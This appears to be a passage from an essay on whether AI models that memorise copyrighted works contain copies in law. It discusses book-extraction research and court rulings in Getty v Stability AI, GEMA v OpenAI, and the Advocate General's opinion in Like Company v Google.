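These results weaken the objection that Harry Potter is atypical but don't fully answer it, since the researchers chose prizewinners and bestsellers as well as less popular books. They also weaken the objection about adversarial conditions. The prompts contained summaries instead of the opening of each passage, and a company building a writing assistant might fine-tune a model in much the same way. But most users never fine-tune a model, and the researchers were looking for memorised text.

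Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the researchers used *The Handmaid's Tale* to test whether the passages were already in the original model. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels brought out about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought out very little, and almost no long passages. None of the fine-tuning texts contained Margaret Atwood's novel, so the long passages must have come from the original training.

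Guadamuz ends his November post by joking that a model asked for its training data should answer like Gandalf in Moria, "I have no memory of this place." Liu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 405B suggest that such an answer would be weak evidence that the model had not memorised the data. Meta released the model in a raw version and a version trained to follow instructions. The raw version returned up to 92% of a book by the five-word measure, with a longest stretch of 2,680 words. The instruction-trained version returned 10.5% to 24.5%, but 50% to 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. An author who had tried only the instruction-trained version, without fine-tuning it, might reasonably have concluded that the model had memorised very little of the book.

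## Whether a memorised work in the weights is a copy in law

Guadamuz's phrase "the proof is in the output" leaves open whether a text the model recites is evidence of a copy already in the weights or is the only infringement. In November 2025, a London court ruled without having to choose between these readings, and a Munich court held that the copy was already in the weights.

### A claim without a copy

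By the time of the London trial, Getty had accepted that Stability AI trained its models outside the UK, and that the prompts that might have produced infringing pictures no longer worked. It dropped its claims over training and outputs. That left its claim of secondary infringement, which in British law covers importing or dealing in infringing copies. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training the models in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

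But according to TechnoLlama, Getty did not claim that the weights contained a reproduction of any of its works. Its case therefore depended on the statute's definition of an infringing copy, which is based on how the article was made. Stability had copied Getty's photographs to make the model, and on Getty's reading that made the model an infringing copy, even if it retained nothing of them.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so an electronic file can be one. But she held that an infringing copy must still be a copy, and she dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)".

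Guadamuz agreed completely, and later called the judge's approach the most rational way to treat memorisation. Her ruling does support him against an owner who argues that a model infringes merely because a developer trained it on the owner's work. But she did not rule on memorisation because, as she noted, there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works through over-exposure to them. She would have had little reason to mention this if she had thought memorisation legally irrelevant. An owner who could show that the model had retained a particular photograph, as it did with the one of Ann Graham Lotz, would have a different case, and the holding that a file can be an article would help that owner.

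Guadamuz expected an appeal because the judge had acknowledged that her interpretation of the statute might be wrong. An appeal on that point would again be decided on the statute's wording, without testing the question of memorisation.

### Nine German songs

GEMA had examples of memorised text. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics of the nine well-known songs in the case. GEMA's lawyers switched off web search so that ChatGPT could not look the lyrics up, then asked it simple questions, such as what a song's chorus was. In some tests they used custom versions that they had instructed to act as a "lyrics expert" that knew all lyrics. ChatGPT returned the first three verses of "Über den Wolken", just over 70 words, and 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad". Some of the other results were as short as 15 words and included invented text.

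According to TechnoLlama, the court first found as a fact that the model had memorised the lyrics, because the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. This is convincing for the longer passages. Neither the questions nor the instructions contained the lyrics, so 70 matching words must have come from the weights. Fifteen words mixed with errors are much weaker evidence, especially in pop songs, which share many stock phrases.

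GEMA has since made the same inference in a case against the music generator Suno. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA gave Suno only the lyrics, a style tag and the title of each song, and argued that the results proved the model itself contained six works. The prompts specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, so they can't explain a matching tune. However, GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and more attempts make a chance resemblance more likely.

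The Munich court then turned to the legal question and treated the German reproduction right as technologically neutral. Courts had already applied it to digitisation, compression and thumbnails. The judges considered it enough for a reproduction that someone with appropriate tools could make the work, or a protected part of it, perceptible again with some probability. They saw no difference in principle between weights and the bits on a hard drive.

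"Some probability" cannot be the whole test, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of words, including novels nobody has written yet. If any probability were enough, every model would contain every book. The court had actual passages in front of it and did not need to say how likely a passage must be, but a later court with only probabilities as evidence would have to set a threshold.

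### Where Guadamuz would draw the line

Guadamuz approves of the idea that a model can hold reproductions. This is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that models contain no copies, especially since he objects in the same post to the idea that the model "contained" the lyrics. If he means that the lyrics were reproduced only when ChatGPT displayed them, then the court was wrong about reproductions in the model, and he should have said so instead of welcoming the point.

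Guadamuz makes a similar shift when he discusses the text and data mining exception. The Munich court held that the exception covers the copies a developer needs to build and analyse a training corpus, as Guadamuz had argued for years, but not copies that remain in the model through memorisation. He calls this "a good line to draw", then restates it as a rule that training will be fine as long as the outputs don't reproduce the works.

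On the court's reasoning, however, the exception does not cover a song memorised in a model's weights, even if nobody ever asks for it. After the ruling, Guadamuz asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Über den Wolken", and it refused on copyright grounds. Despite this refusal, OpenAI would, by the same reasoning, need either a licence or a model that had not memorised the song.

Guadamuz has a better objection to the court's treatment of memorisation as inevitable. As he reads the judgment, if the state of the art cannot prevent memorisation, then training on copyrighted works falls outside the exception altogether. That would be hard to justify, because a model may memorise nine songs and almost nothing of millions of other texts, and it isn't clear why memorising the nine songs should make copying the rest unlawful.

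The digital rights group Open Future read the judgment as more favourable to developers. According to its *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the ruling reaffirms that the exception allows AI training, provided that the training does not lead to memorisation. Even on this reading, developers would have difficulty relying on the exception, because they cannot be sure before training which works the model will memorise.

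The premise that developers cannot prevent memorisation may also become outdated. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes a technique in which the developer leaves random tokens out of the predictions the model learns to make, so that the model is never trained to reproduce a long sequence in full. Another technique, machine unlearning, adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of particular works. If these methods become reliable, a court could more easily treat a memorised song as the result of the developer's choice. But pruning image models only concealed the pictures they had memorised, which is a reason for caution about unlearning.

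Guadamuz disagrees most strongly with the court's decision to hold OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the outputs. The court relied on OpenAI's control over the training data and the model's design (Verfassungsblog, 2025). It contrasted ChatGPT with internet radio recorders, which German courts had treated as neutral tools for private copying. Guadamuz gives no reasons for his disagreement in the post. In their 2026 article, he and his co-authors conclude that individual users are responsible for what models generate.

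This makes a large difference to his rule about outputs. If the weights contain no copies, and the only infringement is an output for which the user is liable, the owner of a memorised song would have no claim against the developer for what the model memorised. The owner could still challenge the original training copies where the law allows it. Guadamuz tells owners who can produce an infringing output that they have a case, but he doesn't say that, on his own view of liability, the case may be against the developer's customer.

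He thought an appeal was almost certain and expected it to test many of the same questions. In the meantime, the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### The case for copies in the weights

According to Zbigniew Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the prevailing view in German and international scholarship is that memorisation in the weights is a reproduction, as the Munich court held.

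American advocates of this view include Cooper, the computer scientist who measured the memorisation of books, and the law professor James Grimmelmann. They argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that a model that has memorised a piece of training data is a "copy" of that data in the copyright sense. They treat memorisation during training as the decisive event. Regurgitation is a symptom of memorisation, and whether it happens depends on the design of the whole system, including any filters around the model. How much a model memorises depends on its developer's choices.

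In response to Guadamuz's complaint about adversarial prompts, they argue that a researcher who extracts a book did not put it in the model, just as someone who guesses a computer's password did not write the files on it. They also reject the comparison between a model and a video recorder, because a recorder copies whatever its owner feeds into it, while a model's training makes it much better at generating some works than others.

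Okoń describes a minority position, held by Leistner and Antoine, that memorisation falls outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify specific works within a model's parameters. Nobody can point to the weights that hold chapter three of a novel, but an encrypted file of the novel is still a copy even though nobody can find chapter three in it without the key. Cooper's probability test also weakens the argument, since it can show whether a given model has memorised a given text, even though it can't show where.

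Several commentators have criticised the Munich ruling. The law firm Freshfields suggests that the court took a possibly inadmissible shortcut when it equated memorisation with reproduction. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* likewise objects that the judges mislabelled memorisation. Jakub Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, complains that they found infringement merely because a work could be reconstructed, without any physical copy in the model. His objection has some force against the phrase "some probability", but less against the evidence, because the lawyers actually got the verses out of the model.

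Lemley and Cooper take a middle position. They find American statutes and case law largely unhelpful, and predict that courts will take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract in outputs. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, including the artists' suit against Stability AI, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

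This test would solve the problem of tiny probabilities, and it would settle some cases easily. Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because it produced almost the whole text from a few opening words. A book that researchers could extract only after further training would be a harder case. The test would bring the law closer to Guadamuz's position, since extractability would decide whether there is a copy. But the copy would still be in the model, and the developer would still be distributing it.

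One drawback is that a model could come to count as a copy without changing. It might be treated as containing no copies for a year, until somebody discovers an easier way to extract a novel from it. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

### Like Company v Google

Guadamuz and his five co-authors developed the opposite position for the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google after the Gemini chatbot summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Bonadio and colleagues point out that the case was a poor test of memorisation, because the article appeared in July 2023 and the training data for that version of Gemini ended in February. But the Hungarian court also asked whether training a language model is an act of reproduction,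 and Guadamuz and his co-authors argue that training as such is not. Their article lists Google as its funder.

They rely on three of the Court's earlier decisions. In *Infopaq*, the Court held that an extract of 11 words can be a reproduction in part if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. But the news-clipping service in that case had scanned and stored the actual words, and the scholars take this to mean that analysing a text without fixing its expression is not copying. In *Pelham*, the Court allowed a musician to use a sample that listeners could not recognise in the new recording. In *Mio/Konektra*, it imposed a similar requirement of recognisability for applied art. The scholars argue that weights do not fix protected expression because they record correlations in which nobody could recognise a particular article. Otherwise, they argue, any model would be a copy of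 all its sources, and a person would infringe copyright by studying a book.

That last step is a good argument against treating a model as a copy of everything in its training data, but it has little bearing on the works the model has memorised. No one could recognise a song from the numbers in an MP3 file without playing it either, and the question in *Pelham* was what people heard. If a court may play the file before deciding whether the work is recognisable, it should presumably be allowed to run the model too.

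The article's definition of memorisation, under which a model "retains concrete snippets rather than only abstract patterns", also creates a problem for its argument. If 11 words can be enough under *Infopaq*, a retained snippet of 25 words could be a reproduction in part, provided the words are original. The scholars reply that the occasional appearance of long passages in outputs does not prove that the parameters are copies, and that developers should deal with such outputs through filters and similar safeguards. They accuse the Munich court of inferring storage from outputs. But they accept that something specific stays in the model, and they don't explain why it stops being expression when the model holds it as numbers.

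Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. At the hearing in March he had asked whether training and output might form one continuous act, a line of questioning Guadamuz found "particularly problematic". In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treats them as separate questions, as Guadamuz would have wanted. But he also thinks that using works to train a language model "involves acts of reproduction". He considers the trained model separately from the stages before and during training.

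Bonadio and colleagues partly agree with Szpunar about training. They accept that developers make short-lived copies while preparing and processing the data, and that these can strictly count as reproductions. They deny only that the learning itself is a reproduction. They also argue that the text and data mining exception covers any copying involved, and Szpunar agrees that the exception generally permits training.

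*EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, explains that the exception's limits still apply. Szpunar reads the lawful access requirement as excluding obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. That could matter a great deal for books, because a developer that trained on a pirated collection like Books3 could not rely on the exception.

Szpunar's advice on chatbot answers concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering, not text in the weights. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, an answer may infringe if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, though facts alone remain free to use. This brings Szpunar closer to Guadamuz, who with his co-authors favours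 a similar test of recognisable outputs. He differs from Guadamuz in that he would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

His opinion does not bind the judges, who were beginning their deliberations when he delivered it. He calls some of his views on training provisional and reserves the right to refine them in future cases. He also advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If the judges follow that advice, they will not rule on whether a model's weights can contain a copy.
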